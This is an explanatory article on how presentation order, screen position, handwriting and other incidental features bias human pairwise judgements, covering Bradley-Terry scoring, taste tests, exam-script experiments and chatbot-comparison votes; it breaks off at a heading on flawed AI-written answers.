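# How position, design and brand cues bias human pairwise judgements, and how ranking models correct for them

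## What is a pairwise judgement, and when is a feature irrelevant to it?

In a pairwise judgement, a person compares two items and picks the one with more of a stated property, such as the better essay, the web page more relevant to a search, or the harder exam question. Researchers collect many such choices and turn them into a ranking. Examiners have used the method on students' scripts, search companies use it on web pages, and public chatbot rankings are based on visitors' votes between two answers. The person who chooses is the rater (many sources write judge, assessor, worker or annotator), and the property is the criterion.

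Raters also respond to incidental features, meaning those the criterion gives them no reason to consider, such as whether an item is on the left, how neat it looks, or whose logo it carries. If one of these features sways enough raters in the same direction, it biases the ranking in that direction too.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale using only people's judgements that one seems better than another. Thurstone noticed that the same person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and he used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens are. The more often people confuse them, the closer together they must lie on the scale. His method first requires someone to specify what the raters are to compare.

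### Why ask for a choice instead of a grade

Grades work well only if raters use the scale in the same way, but raters use it differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators gave scores from 1 to 5. The harshest annotator's scores averaged 2.30, and the most generous annotator's averaged 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

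Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, attribute part of this problem to personal thresholds. Two raters may see the same amount of toxicity in an online comment and still disagree over whether it is enough to call the comment toxic. If they instead judge which of two comments is more toxic, they don't need a threshold, because they compare the comments with each other. Examiners call the same problem severity. A harsh marker is harsh to both scripts, so the harshness cannot change which one wins. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) concedes this point to advocates of comparative judgement.

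Raters tend to agree more when they choose between two items than when they grade each one. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six experienced assessors judged web pages for 51 search queries, sometimes by grading each page on a five-point scale and sometimes by choosing between two pages. When one assessor preferred a page, another agreed about three times in four. When the researchers derived preferences from the grades instead, agreement fell to about two in three. That lower figure depends on their decision to break ties between equally graded pages at random. If assessors had agreed on more than 80% of the tied pairs, agreement would have been higher with grades than with choices.

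Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, found a similar advantage among crowd workers, who are less practised. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.50 when workers had to choose between two documents, but 0.25 when they could also call the two equivalent. It was 0.17 when they graded documents on three levels, or 0.27 with the upper two grades merged.

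Studies disagree on whether choosing between two items is faster than grading one. Carterette and colleagues' assessors took a median of 2.87 seconds per choice and 6.33 per grade. Hui and Berberich's workers averaged 34 seconds on a pair and 24 on a single document, since a pair gave them two documents to read. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), with eight raters, found choices faster and more consistent. Which method is faster probably depends on how long the items take to read.

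There is weaker support for another claim advocates often make, that people are better at comparing than at grading. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* points out that Donald Laming, the psychologist they usually cite for this, thought people were not much good at either. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, tested the claim on 20 sets of exam data. For each pair of scripts, Gill checked whether an examiner's direct choice between the two or a comparison of their original marks was the better guide to the candidates' marks on their other papers. The marks did better in 16 of the 20 sets. Gill concludes that the method works because it pools many quick choices, and that comparing has no special advantage in itself. If that is right, the method's accuracy depends heavily on which errors pooling can and cannot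 remove.

### From choices to scores

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 essays make 4,950, but raters don't need to judge them all. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, cite a common rule of thumb of ten comparisons per item, or 1,000 for the 100 essays. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found this generally sufficient across 101 data sets. A subset of pairs is enough because choices are mostly consistent. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, they will usually prefer A to C. In Hui and Berberich's data, this held for 96% of triples when workers had to choose, but only 75% when they could declare a tie.

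The simplest way to rank items is to count each one's wins, but an essay may win often because it faced weak opponents. Counting is often good enough, but when Jones (2025) reanalysed published studies in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, raw counts gave less reliable and less valid results than a fitted model in about a fifth of cases.

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a score, an unobserved number that stands for the item's quality, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

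P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of items i and j. Equal scores give each item a one-half chance of winning. If i leads by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so i should win about 73% of the time. The score difference equals the logarithm of the odds of winning (*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, 2022), which is why its unit is called the logit. A lead of 1 logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Chess Elo ratings commonly use the same curve in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so 1 logit is about 174 points.

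In practice, the scores are unknown and have to be estimated from the raters' choices. Maximum likelihood estimation does this by finding the scores that make those choices most probable. Suppose A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, B beat C in 73 of 100, and nobody compared A with C. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit these results almost exactly. The gap between A and C is then 2 logits, which means A should beat C 88% of the time.

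Scores of 11, 10 and 9 fit the comparisons as well as scores of 1, 0 and −1, because only the differences between scores matter. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) therefore fixes the zero point by making the scores sum to zero. The comparisons must also link all the items. If two groups of essays are never compared with each other, the data can't show how far apart the groups are. If one group wins every comparison with the other, a larger gap always fits better, so the estimated gap has no finite value.

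The score reflects whatever influenced the raters' choices, and the researcher labels it "quality" afterwards. Nothing in the formula ensures that it measures the criterion.

### Random error and bias

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters have a bias of 0.5 logits towards the one on the left. The left answer then wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. With 100 raters, its observed share of wins will usually fall between about 53% and 72%, and with 10,000, between 61% and 63%. Adding raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. If the same answer were always on the left, the fitted scores would put it half a logit ahead, even though the two are equally good.

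The same pull does more damage to close pairs than to lopsided ones:

| True lead of the left item | Left wins, no pull | Left wins, pull of 0.5 to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 62% |
| 1 logit | 73% | 82% |
| 2 logits | 88% | 92% |
| 3 logits | 95% | 97% |

Close pairs are also the most informative. By Jones and Davies's formula for the standard error, a choice between two nearly equal scripts adds about three times as much information about a score as a choice in which one script had a 91% chance of winning. A researcher who saves money by asking mainly about close pairs is therefore asking about the pairs most open to bias.

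In the model of Narimanzadeh and colleagues, each rater attaches a weight to every feature of an item, including unwanted ones. An unwanted feature adds only noise if its weights average to zero across raters; otherwise it adds bias. For example, if half the raters feel the 0.5-logit pull to the left and the other half feel an equal pull to the right, the two halves choose the left of two equally good items 62% and 38% of the time, so the whole group splits evenly. The pulls don't cancel exactly when the items are unequal. At a true lead of 1 logit, the mixed group picks the better item 72% of the time instead of 73%. This kind of noise brings the scores slightly closer together but doesn't change their order.

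Asking raters to choose removes differences in their thresholds, but Narimanzadeh and colleagues state that it does not remove a bias the raters share. A shared bias can even make raters look more reliable. Two raters who pick at random between equal answers agree half the time. If both have the bias towards the left answer and see the same layout, they agree 53% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters kept to the criterion. Thurstone thought it safe to pool a group's judgements as long as prejudices about particular elements of a specimen did not split the group. A prejudice that everybody holds causes no such split, so it is harder to detect.

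### Display, item and maker

Incidental features differ in what they are attached to, and this decides what an experimenter can do about them.

Position is a property of the display. Swapping two essays on a screen doesn't change their text, so the experimenter can assign positions freely, for example by tossing a coin for each pair. Random ordering relies on this freedom, and so do order terms, which add the advantage of one position to the model.

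Design features are part of the item itself. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019), which studies crowdsourced comparisons, gives the examples of a search page's visual style and colourful objects on it that are unrelated to the query. For exam scripts, *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* examined four features that might be irrelevant: general appearance, handwriting, spelling with punctuation and grammar, and whether a student left a question blank or answered it wrongly. Handwriting can't be randomly reassigned between existing scripts, so someone has to copy them out again. With a chatbot's answer, removing the headings may also make the argument harder to follow.

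A source cue, such as a name, logo, label or recognisable style, indicates who made an item. An experimenter can hide a logo or attach a false one, but cannot change which company wrote an answer, and raters may still recognise the company's style after its name is removed.

In ordinary data, an item keeps the same design and source in every comparison. If a chatbot always writes in bulleted lists, its score reflects both the quality of its answers and how much voters like bulleted lists. Chatbot leaderboards try to remove the effects of length and formatting with an adjustment called style control. But any such adjustment may fail to separate these effects from real quality, since careful writers may also format carefully.

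### Irrelevance depends on the criterion

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), called variation in test scores "construct-irrelevant" when it comes from something other than the construct, the property the test is meant to measure. For example, students who know their history but read poorly will lose marks on a history test written in needlessly difficult prose. In a pairwise judgement, the construct is the criterion the rater is asked to apply.

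Messick also warned that people will argue over what is irrelevant. His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted in their standards.

Web search gives a sharper example, because two research teams used similar material but treated different features as irrelevant. Carterette and colleagues told their assessors to consider a page's topic, how easily a reader could find the relevant part, and how far to trust the site. Under those guidelines, a clean layout and a reputable web address were good reasons to prefer a page. Bugakova and colleagues wanted comparisons of search results to reflect only the relevance of the content, so they treated page style as a source of bias. Neither team was mistaken, because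 they were measuring different things, but a correction suited to one team's data would have distorted the other's.

The same is true of chatbot answers. Headings and bullet points don't affect accuracy, so formatting is irrelevant when raters are asked which answer is more accurate, though it may be relevant when they are asked which answer a reader would prefer. Raters asked only "Which is better?" have to decide for themselves whether formatting counts. Clarke and Vtyurina (2020) observe that preference questions make it easy to bring in considerations that ordinary relevance grades leave out, which they list as an advantage. It is an advantage if the researcher wants those considerations included. Position is different, because it is hard to think of a sensible criterion by which an essay is better for being shown on the left.

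Researchers in education often keep the criterion short on purpose. Jones and Davies list examples such as "the better writing" and, for students' explanations of p-values, "the best conceptual understanding". Advocates argue that experts can recognise such qualities more easily than they can define them in a marking scheme. They may well be right, but a short criterion doesn't specify whether spelling counts. Spelling surely matters at least a little to "the better writing", but it should not affect a judgement of who best understands p-values. A rater who marks a student down for misspelling "hypothesis" in that task is using an irrelevant feature.

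## How much do presentation order and screen position change the choice?

An experimenter can change an item's position without changing the item, so the effect of position is fairly easy to measure. Half the raters see the items in one order, half see them in the reverse order, and the experimenter counts how often the first item wins. Without a position effect, the first item wins 50% of the time overall, even if raters prefer one of the items. For example, if 66% of people prefer cola A to cola B, A wins 66% of the time when it comes first and B wins 34% of the time when it comes first, which averages to 50%.

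The measured share of choices that go to the first or top option varies widely. In a large chewing-gum test, about 60% of people preferred the gum they tried first. Programmers using a code editor took the top suggestion 86% of the time, while votes on a French chatbot site split almost exactly evenly between the two positions.

### Taste tests

In a paired taste test, people try two products one after the other, usually with water or a cracker in between, and say which they prefer. *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) reviews several tests in which the first product had an advantage. Berdy (1969) pooled six tests of cakes and breakfast cereals and found that two-thirds of people chose the product they tried first. Greenberg (1963) compared two kinds of matzo and found that each won among the people who tasted it first, though neither won overall. Dean (1980) reported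 the same bias for fried foods and soft drinks.

Hunt's own data came from a commercial study of 8,000 gum chewers in ten American shopping malls. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited, and then chewed another for 12 minutes. Half of them saw the brands. When asked which gum they liked better overall, 63.4% of those who did not see the brands chose the first, an advantage of 0.55 logits for the first gum. Among those who saw the brands, 58.2% chose the first, an advantage of 0.33 logits.

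People then compared the same two gums on 15 more questions, and the advantage of the first gum depended on the question:

| Question | Chose first gum, brand hidden | Chose first gum, brand shown |
|---|---|---|
| Better aroma | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Liked better overall | 63.4% | 58.2% |
| Longer-lasting taste | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Stronger flavour | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| Softer | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Sticks more to teeth or dental work | 42.6% | 46.5% |

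People more often named the second gum as the one that stuck to their teeth, which is a fault. If they had just tended to name the first gum, they would have named it here too. They may have formed a better opinion of the first gum and answered the other questions to match. They may also have remembered the stickiness of the second gum better because they had just chewed it. This result is less secure than the others because 46.9% of people gave no preference on this question.

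Order does not always matter. In *Position bias in paired product tests*, Day (1969) ran 15 tests covering every pair of six experimental foods and found no order effect, according to Hunt. Day had chosen foods that differed widely, and suspected that order matters only when products are hard to tell apart. To check, Day ran two more tests with 85 people each. The test with two obviously different products showed no order effect, while the one with two samples of the same product showed a lean that was not statistically significant. With only 85 people, the first product's share has to reach about 62% to be significant, so Day could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the gum study.

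Mitchell (1956) had already found clearer support for the same idea with four pairs of whiskey samples, ranging from identical to very different. The first sample's advantage grew as the pairs became more alike. It was highly significant for the identical pair and not significant for the most different one.

An order bias of constant size would also produce this pattern, because it changes more choices when the two options are closely matched than when one is strongly preferred. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that people rely more on order when a choice is hard.

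### Tests with two identical samples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave people pairs of identical samples ("placebo pairs") of potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people reported a preference, even though the test let them say they had none. False preferences were slightly less common when people rated how much they liked each sample instead of choosing between them.

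A false preference between identical samples can arise without a position effect, because people who feel they ought to choose may just guess. The first and second samples will then each be chosen about half the time. An uneven split means that something in the procedure favours one sample. That could be its position or its label, since testers usually identify samples by number and people may like some numbers more than others. Testers therefore have to vary the number codes as well as the order.

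Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 American and 192 Japanese subjects six pairs of grapefruit juices; in three pairs, the juices were identical. They found no clear tendency to choose the first juice or the one with the higher code number. With nearly 300 people each judging three identical pairs, a bias as large as the one in the gum study should have been visible. The researchers suggest that their procedure may have prevented the biases, but they still recommend balancing positions and using two sets of codes.

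The two groups did differ in how often they said "no preference" for identical pairs: Americans did so 24% of the time and Japanese subjects 9%. If a test forces a choice, people with no preference have to guess, and position probably sways guesses more easily than real preferences. The size of a position effect may therefore depend partly on whether raters can declare a tie.

### Order in time and place on a screen

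Taste tests vary which item people try first. A screen usually shows both items at once, so the experimenter varies their positions instead. People who read from left to right will usually read the left-hand item first, so if they favour it, the reason could be either that it is on the left or that they read it first. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing the items one at a time and varying the side on which each appears.

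People may also stop before they reach the end of a long list. In *Eliminating order effects in association tasks without using randomisation*, Durbach and Lloyd (2015) asked 4,000 Americans which statements applied to brands of laundry detergent. In a list of 18 statements, people who used a brand were 24 percentage points more likely to tick a statement at the top than one near the bottom. For people who only knew the brand, the gap was 6 points. In a list of eight, the gap was 10 points for users and zero for people who only knew the brand, but the shorter list also contained different statements.

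Durbach and Lloyd think people look for reasons to tick a statement and stop once they have ticked enough. Brand users find these reasons more easily because all the statements were positive. Other studies they review found that people favour early items in written lists but late ones in lists read aloud.

Position also affects which songs people choose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and AI agents choosing from a list of 48 songs. It reports that people favoured songs early in the list far more than most of the AI models did, probably because few people explore the whole list. In one condition the songs were ordered by popularity, so some of the apparent crowd-following may have been a preference for the top of the page.

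These figures probably overstate the effect for pairs. Comparing two items normally requires looking at both, but a person can tick the third statement in a list without reading the tenth.

### Dulled senses and fading attention

One explanation for a first-item advantage is that people judge the first item with a fresh palate or a fresh mind. In experiments that Hunt reviews, people gave higher ratings to meats they tasted earlier in a series of four, and lower ratings to foods in the second half of sessions with up to 12 samples. Reading may work similarly. One programmer in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an observational study of people using an AI coding assistant, inspected the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest.

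If tiredness is the cause, the first item should gain in every pair, and a longer rest should reduce its advantage. The effect should change the most choices in close pairs, where a small loss of appeal can change which item wins. But fading attention could also help the second item, for example if a rater skims the second answer and misses a mistake in it.

Mitchell proposed a variant for taste, in which the first whiskey leaves a trace in the nervous system that makes the second seem stronger and so less pleasant. To test this, he gave half his subjects an extra whiskey before the two being compared. Only the group without the extra drink favored the first sample. Mitchell took this as support, since in the other group both test samples followed another whiskey. Hunt objects that the second test sample still followed more whiskey than the first, so it should have been at a disadvantage.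 Mitchell's explanation works only if the trace stops growing after one drink.

### Unequal weighting: the time-order error

Psychologists knew about order effects long before market researchers did. In 1860 Gustav Fechner observed that the order in which people lift two weights affects how they compare them. Researchers have since found this effect, called the time-order error, in hearing, vision and taste, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts.

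A common account holds that people give the two stimuli different weights, and fill in the rest from a general sense of what such stimuli are like. In the sensation weighting model, which Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, applied to judgements of duration, a person compares two mixtures. Each combines a stimulus with an internal reference level. If both stimuli have the same reference level R, the perceived difference is:

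D = w₁(x₁ − R) − w₂(x₂ − R)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the first and second stimulus, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If D is positive, the first seems stronger. When the weights are equal, order makes no difference.

Suppose a person feels a series of vibrations that average 34 Hz, so R is 34. As an illustration, let the first vibration in each pair have a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.9. Two identical vibrations of 38 Hz then give D = 0.7 × 4 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.8, so the second seems faster. Two identical vibrations of 30 Hz give D = +0.8, so the first seems faster. The direction of the error depends on whether the pair is above or below the average.

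Order also changes how easy it is to tell different stimuli apart. With the same weights, the perceived difference between 36 Hz and 38 Hz is 2.2 when 36 Hz comes first and 1.0 when 38 Hz comes first.

Some researchers describe this as memory drifting. *Prior and Present Evidence* supposes that while a person waits for the second vibration, their memory of the first moves towards the average of the vibrations used, which was 34 Hz. That makes the two seem further apart in some orders and closer together in others. *The influence of prior experience and expected timing on vibrotactile discrimination* cautions that there is no direct evidence that a memory trace literally drifts. People may instead use the average in place of the first stimulus on some trials. Either way, they have to learn what is typical. *Time-order-errors and duration ranges in the Episodic Temporal Generalization task*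 found that with sounds shorter than a second, the error appeared only after the researchers increased the number of trials.

Timing can also reverse the bias. Jamieson and Petrusic (1976), as summarised by Hunt, found that listeners comparing two tones chose the second more often. Listeners favoured the first when the gap between the tones was longer, and the bias disappeared when they received feedback on their answers.

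These experiments used simple stimuli, so it is uncertain how far the model applies to essays or chatbot answers. If it does apply, and raters give less weight to the item they read first, they will favor the second of two equally strong essays but the first of two equally weak ones. A study that included both kinds of pair could find no average order effect, even though order had changed many individual choices.

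### Falling back on a habitual side

A third explanation is that people who can't see a difference fall back on a habit, such as choosing the left. *Isomorphic decisional biases across perceptual tasks* tested this with simple visual tasks in which each person made 1,000 choices a day. People differed in which side they favoured and how strongly, but each person's pattern was stable from day to day. The patterns were especially distinct when the stimuli were hard to tell apart. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* likewise found that the biases of 14 people were similar from one day to the next.

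On this account, the direction varies between people and the effect should vanish when one item is clearly better. A constant pull, by contrast, has the same strength in logits for every pair. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs pairs with known differences in quality and must check whether the pull shrinks in logits, not just in percentage points, as the difference grows.

An apparent response habit may also come from perception. A person who often answers "down" when judging the tilt of a pattern may prefer the "down" key or may see the pattern as tilted that way. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* separates these explanations by having 17 participants judge the same patterns against an imagined reference point, sometimes on the right and sometimes on the left. Moving the reference point reverses which answer goes with a clockwise tilt,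 so people who misperceive the tilt change their usual answer, while those who prefer a key keep pressing it.

A similar check would work for pairwise judgements. If raters favour the left item when asked which is better, the researcher can ask other raters which is worse. Raters who think the left item is better will choose the right item, but those who click left out of habit will still do so.

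### People comparing AI outputs

The largest effect comes from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, analysed 11,604 votes by 1,642 users and found that users chose the top completion 86% of the time. If neither position had better code on average, as random ordering should ensure, this corresponds to an effect of about 1.8 logits, more than three times the effect in the gum study.

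The top completion was also easier to accept, because it took only Tab, while the bottom one took Shift and Tab together. Chi and colleagues argue that users were not pressing Tab automatically, because they took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 to choose the bottom. But 6 seconds may be enough to read one short piece of code and accept it. Users also took longer to choose the bottom completion when the two were more alike, which suggests careful comparison. Choices of the top completion showed no such trend, so many users who chose it may have found it good enough without judging it better than the other.

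Studies of chatbot answers have found much smaller effects. In Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people from 52 countries saw four answers side by side in random positions. The researchers also ran the experiment with an AI model simulating each participant, and these simulated users had much stronger position biases than the people.

Visitors to Compar:IA, a French government site, compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes and found that the answer labelled A won 49.94% of them. The margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers note, however, that the even split fits the "balanced construction" of the published data. If preparing the data involved relabelling answers, the figure would be little evidence of how screen position affects votes.

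*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred response B, the second in each pair, almost exactly 50% of the time in 27,734 comparisons, but this is not evidence that they ignored position. The researchers had merged three existing datasets and randomly relabelled the responses in each pair as A or B, so B would have won about half the time even if every rater had always chosen the answer on the left. The relabelled pairs do test the position bias of the three AI models that judged them, because the models saw the responses in the new order. They chose B between 52% and 61% of the time.

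A position's share of wins measures the position effect only if the better items are equally likely to appear in either position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of paid annotators' choices between two AI responses, preferences differed by 5.1% between the positions. The annotators may have had a position bias, but stronger models may also have written more of the responses in one position. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the examples people saw, so people who chose correctly would appear to favour second place.

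### What an even average can hide

Even if the Compar:IA figure does refer to screen position, individual visitors could still strongly favour one side. If half of them usually chose the left answer and the other half the right, the result would be the same 50% as if no one favoured either side.

The difference is visible only in individual records. Someone with no side habit who judges 50 pairs in random order will usually choose the left answer between 36% and 64% of the time. If many people choose it about 80% or 20% of the time, they have side habits, whatever the group average is. This check requires knowing who cast each vote, so it can't be run on the Compar:IA data, which contain no user identifiers. It is worth doing where possible because some crowd workers choose the same side almost every time.

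When some raters favour the left and others the right, their biases largely cancel in a ranking if each item appears equally often on both sides for each group. These habits still waste votes, because a person who always clicks left provides no information about quality. And if an item usually appears on the left for people who favour the left, it gains an advantage that doesn't show up in the overall average.

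### What decides the size and direction

These studies differ most in whether people had to consider both items. Position affected choices most when people could choose before looking at every option, as in long lists and the code editor. The effort needed to choose the second item may also matter, but nobody has separated the effect of pressing an extra key in Copilot Arena from that of the item's lower position on the screen.

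Evidence on whether order matters more when items are similar is less consistent. Mitchell's whiskey tests support Day's idea that order matters most when products are hard to tell apart, but Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear effect with identical juices. Hunt tested the idea in three ways. Brand names should make products easier to tell apart, and the order effect was smaller when people saw them. Women do better than men on some tests of taste and smell, so Hunt expected them to show less order bias, but 62.6% of women chose the first gum overall, compared with 58.1% of men. Hunt also expected a larger effect among older people, but the differences between age groups were not significant.

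The direction of the order effect is even harder to predict. Penny and colleagues (1972), whose results Hunt reports, examined 463 product tests. The first product led by at least two percentage points in 145 tests and the second in 165, but the pattern differed by product type. In the 247 food tests, the second product led in 115 and the first in 60. In the 216 tests of household products and toiletries, the first led in 85 and the second in 50. Penny and colleagues did not report sample sizes, and many of these leads could be due to chance, but chance alone should not produce opposite patterns in the two groups.

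The food results are also the opposite of what tired palates would produce, and they conflict with most of the other taste tests. Different rest times between samples might explain this, since a longer gap reversed the bias with tones, but no study has tested that across the range of products in Penny's collection. Until someone does, researchers can't rely on a position effect measured with one product or screen layout to predict the effect with another, and they need to vary the order in their own task to find its direction.

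## How much does an item's appearance change judgements of its content?

A neat essay may win because raters like neatness, or because students who write neatly also tend to write well. Comparing neat essays with untidy ones can't separate these explanations, so researchers can make two versions of the same essay that differ only in appearance and check which does better.

In the main experiment with exam scripts, hard-to-read handwriting and blank answers each lowered scores by about five marks out of 60, but each estimate is based on only ten scripts. The evidence on length is stronger. Padding peer reviews with repetition raised their ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

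### Exam scripts copied out by hand

For *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) asked ten experienced examiners to rank scripts from a physical education exam that students in England usually take at 16. None of the exam's 60 marks were for spelling or presentation. The examiners ranked 40 scripts from 2018 alongside 40 from 2019, as they might when checking that two years' grades represent the same standard. The researchers altered only the 2019 scripts, changing a different feature in each of four groups of ten.

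Forty volunteers copied out the scripts. To study crossings-out, spelling and blanks, each volunteer wrote two versions of a script in the same handwriting. One was a faithful copy of the student's work. In the other, the volunteer removed crossings-out and stray insertions, corrected the spelling, punctuation and grammar, or left blank some answers that had earned no marks. To study handwriting, the researchers picked scripts that were hard to read and had a volunteer copy each one legibly.

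Each examiner saw only one version of each 2019 script and did not know that the scripts had been altered. Each examiner ranked 20 packs of four scripts from best to worst. Each ranking contains six pairwise results, which gives 120 per examiner. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, and compared the scores of the two versions. The 95% intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

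| Change to the script | Effect in logits | 95% interval | Effect in marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible handwriting | +0.93 | −0.02 to +1.88 | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −1.04 | −1.92 to −0.16 | −5.2 | 0.026 |
| Corrected spelling, punctuation and grammar | +0.25 | −0.45 to +0.95 | +1.3 | 0.444 |
| No crossings-out or insertions | +0.19 | −1.28 to +1.66 | +1.0 | 0.776 |

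If the estimates are right, a legible copy would beat its hard-to-read original 72% of the time, and a script with wrong answers would beat the same script with blanks 74% of the time. But four tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by four, to 1.25%, and neither result is significant at that level.

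The two null results are just as uncertain. The interval for spelling includes a gain of nearly five marks, as large as the estimate for handwriting, although Chambers and Cunningham consider their result, together with earlier studies, strong evidence that spelling has no effect. The interval for crossings-out is even wider, from a loss of six marks to a gain of eight.

The scripts in that test were also extreme cases. The original scripts had at most two blank answers, and the altered versions had between six and fourteen. Ordinary differences between scripts probably affect judgements less.

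The researchers also watched each examiner think aloud for about half an hour. Seven mentioned missing answers, six mentioned handwriting and five mentioned crossings-out or similar untidiness. These remarks show what examiners noticed, but an examiner can notice a crossing-out and disregard it, or react to handwriting without mentioning it. The same limit applies to *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements* (Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, 2025), in which judges of English learners' writing reported using relevant criteria.

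### Blank answers in a chemistry exam

Chambers and Cunningham modelled their experiment on one by Tom Bramley (2009), in which six examiners each ranked 40 chemistry scripts in two rounds. They saw the original version of a script in one round and the altered version in the other, in random order, and did not know that two versions existed. Scripts with wrong answers again did better than scripts with blanks, this time by 0.85 logits. Scripts with improved written English gained 0.42 logits, which was not clearly different from zero.

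Bramley's result for blanks is about 2.1 marks, less than half of Chambers and Cunningham's 5.2, although the two are similar in logits, which measure how reliably examiners prefer one script to another. Bramley's examiners separated scripts more consistently, so a smaller difference in marks produced a gap of one logit.

The statistical support for Bramley's result depends on the test. His own test of the average effect gave p = 0.004, but the effect varied between scripts by more than chance would explain. Chambers and Cunningham describe the result as not statistically significant. Still, two experiments with different subjects and examiners found effects in the same direction, which makes the penalty for blanks more credible than either experiment does alone.

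This penalty is less clearly a bias. A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks, but a wrong answer may show some understanding, or reveal a misconception that a blank would have hidden. Two of Bramley's examiners said that blanks made a worse impression, and two said the opposite. The penalty is a bias if the criterion is the number of marks a script deserves, but perhaps not if it is how much the student knows.

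Bramley also changed where the marks came from while keeping the total the same. Scripts were judged 0.64 logits better when more of their marks came from questions that an examiner had identified as "good chemistry". So examiners may prefer one of two scripts with equal marks for reasons unrelated to appearance.

### Does a mark scheme prevent handwriting bias?

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes a 1927 experiment in which James had teachers score four average compositions, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later the teachers scored them again, with each composition in the other handwriting. The legible versions scored nine points higher.

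Later studies of formal exams often found no such effect. Massey (1983) and Baird (1998), as cited by Chambers and Cunningham, found that handwriting did not affect grades when highly trained British examiners used well-developed mark schemes. Meadows and Billington (2005) weighed the older and newer findings in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*. They conclude, in a passage quoted by the British education magazine Tes, that on balance experienced examiners are not susceptible to this bias.

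A detailed mark scheme could explain the difference. It lists the points that earn marks, so handwriting can have little effect on the mark once an examiner has deciphered a point. An examiner who decides only which script is better overall can rely more on a general impression.

Examiners also often mark one question at a time. Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014) explains that an examiner who marks a whole script may carry an impression from one answer to the next, and that giving each question to a different examiner can limit this. One of Chambers and Cunningham's examiners similarly said that prejudice about handwriting was less obvious when they marked everyone's answers to one question before moving to the next.

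There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Chambers and Cunningham's examiners had the mark schemes and were experienced in using them. Suto and Novaković (2012), whom they cite, found that handwriting had no great influence on any of three ways of judging scripts, including paired comparison and ranking. The 2012 study looked for associations between script features and examiners' judgements, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, but it gives no sign that comparing scripts creates a handwriting bias.

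The difference could also come from the choice of scripts, since Chambers and Cunningham deliberately picked ones that were hard to read. In normal marking, an examiner who can't read an answer is supposed to ask a senior colleague. There may also be no difference, because their interval for handwriting barely includes zero. None of these studies randomly assigned examiners to either mark or compare the same pairs of versions, which would be needed to settle the question.

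No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments* argues that handwriting bias is more likely in traditional marking, where only one teacher sees each script. The company runs comparative judgement assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Using several judges reduces the effect of one teacher's unusual dislike of messy handwriting, but not of a dislike that most of them share.

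The company compared 60 Australian pupils' results on handwritten work, judged in pairs, with their results on a typed national test. Six pupils did much worse on the handwritten work, and handwriting seemed to play a part for some of them. But the pupils wrote different texts for the two assessments, and some may write better when they type, so the comparison doesn't settle the question either.

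### Flawed answers written by AI

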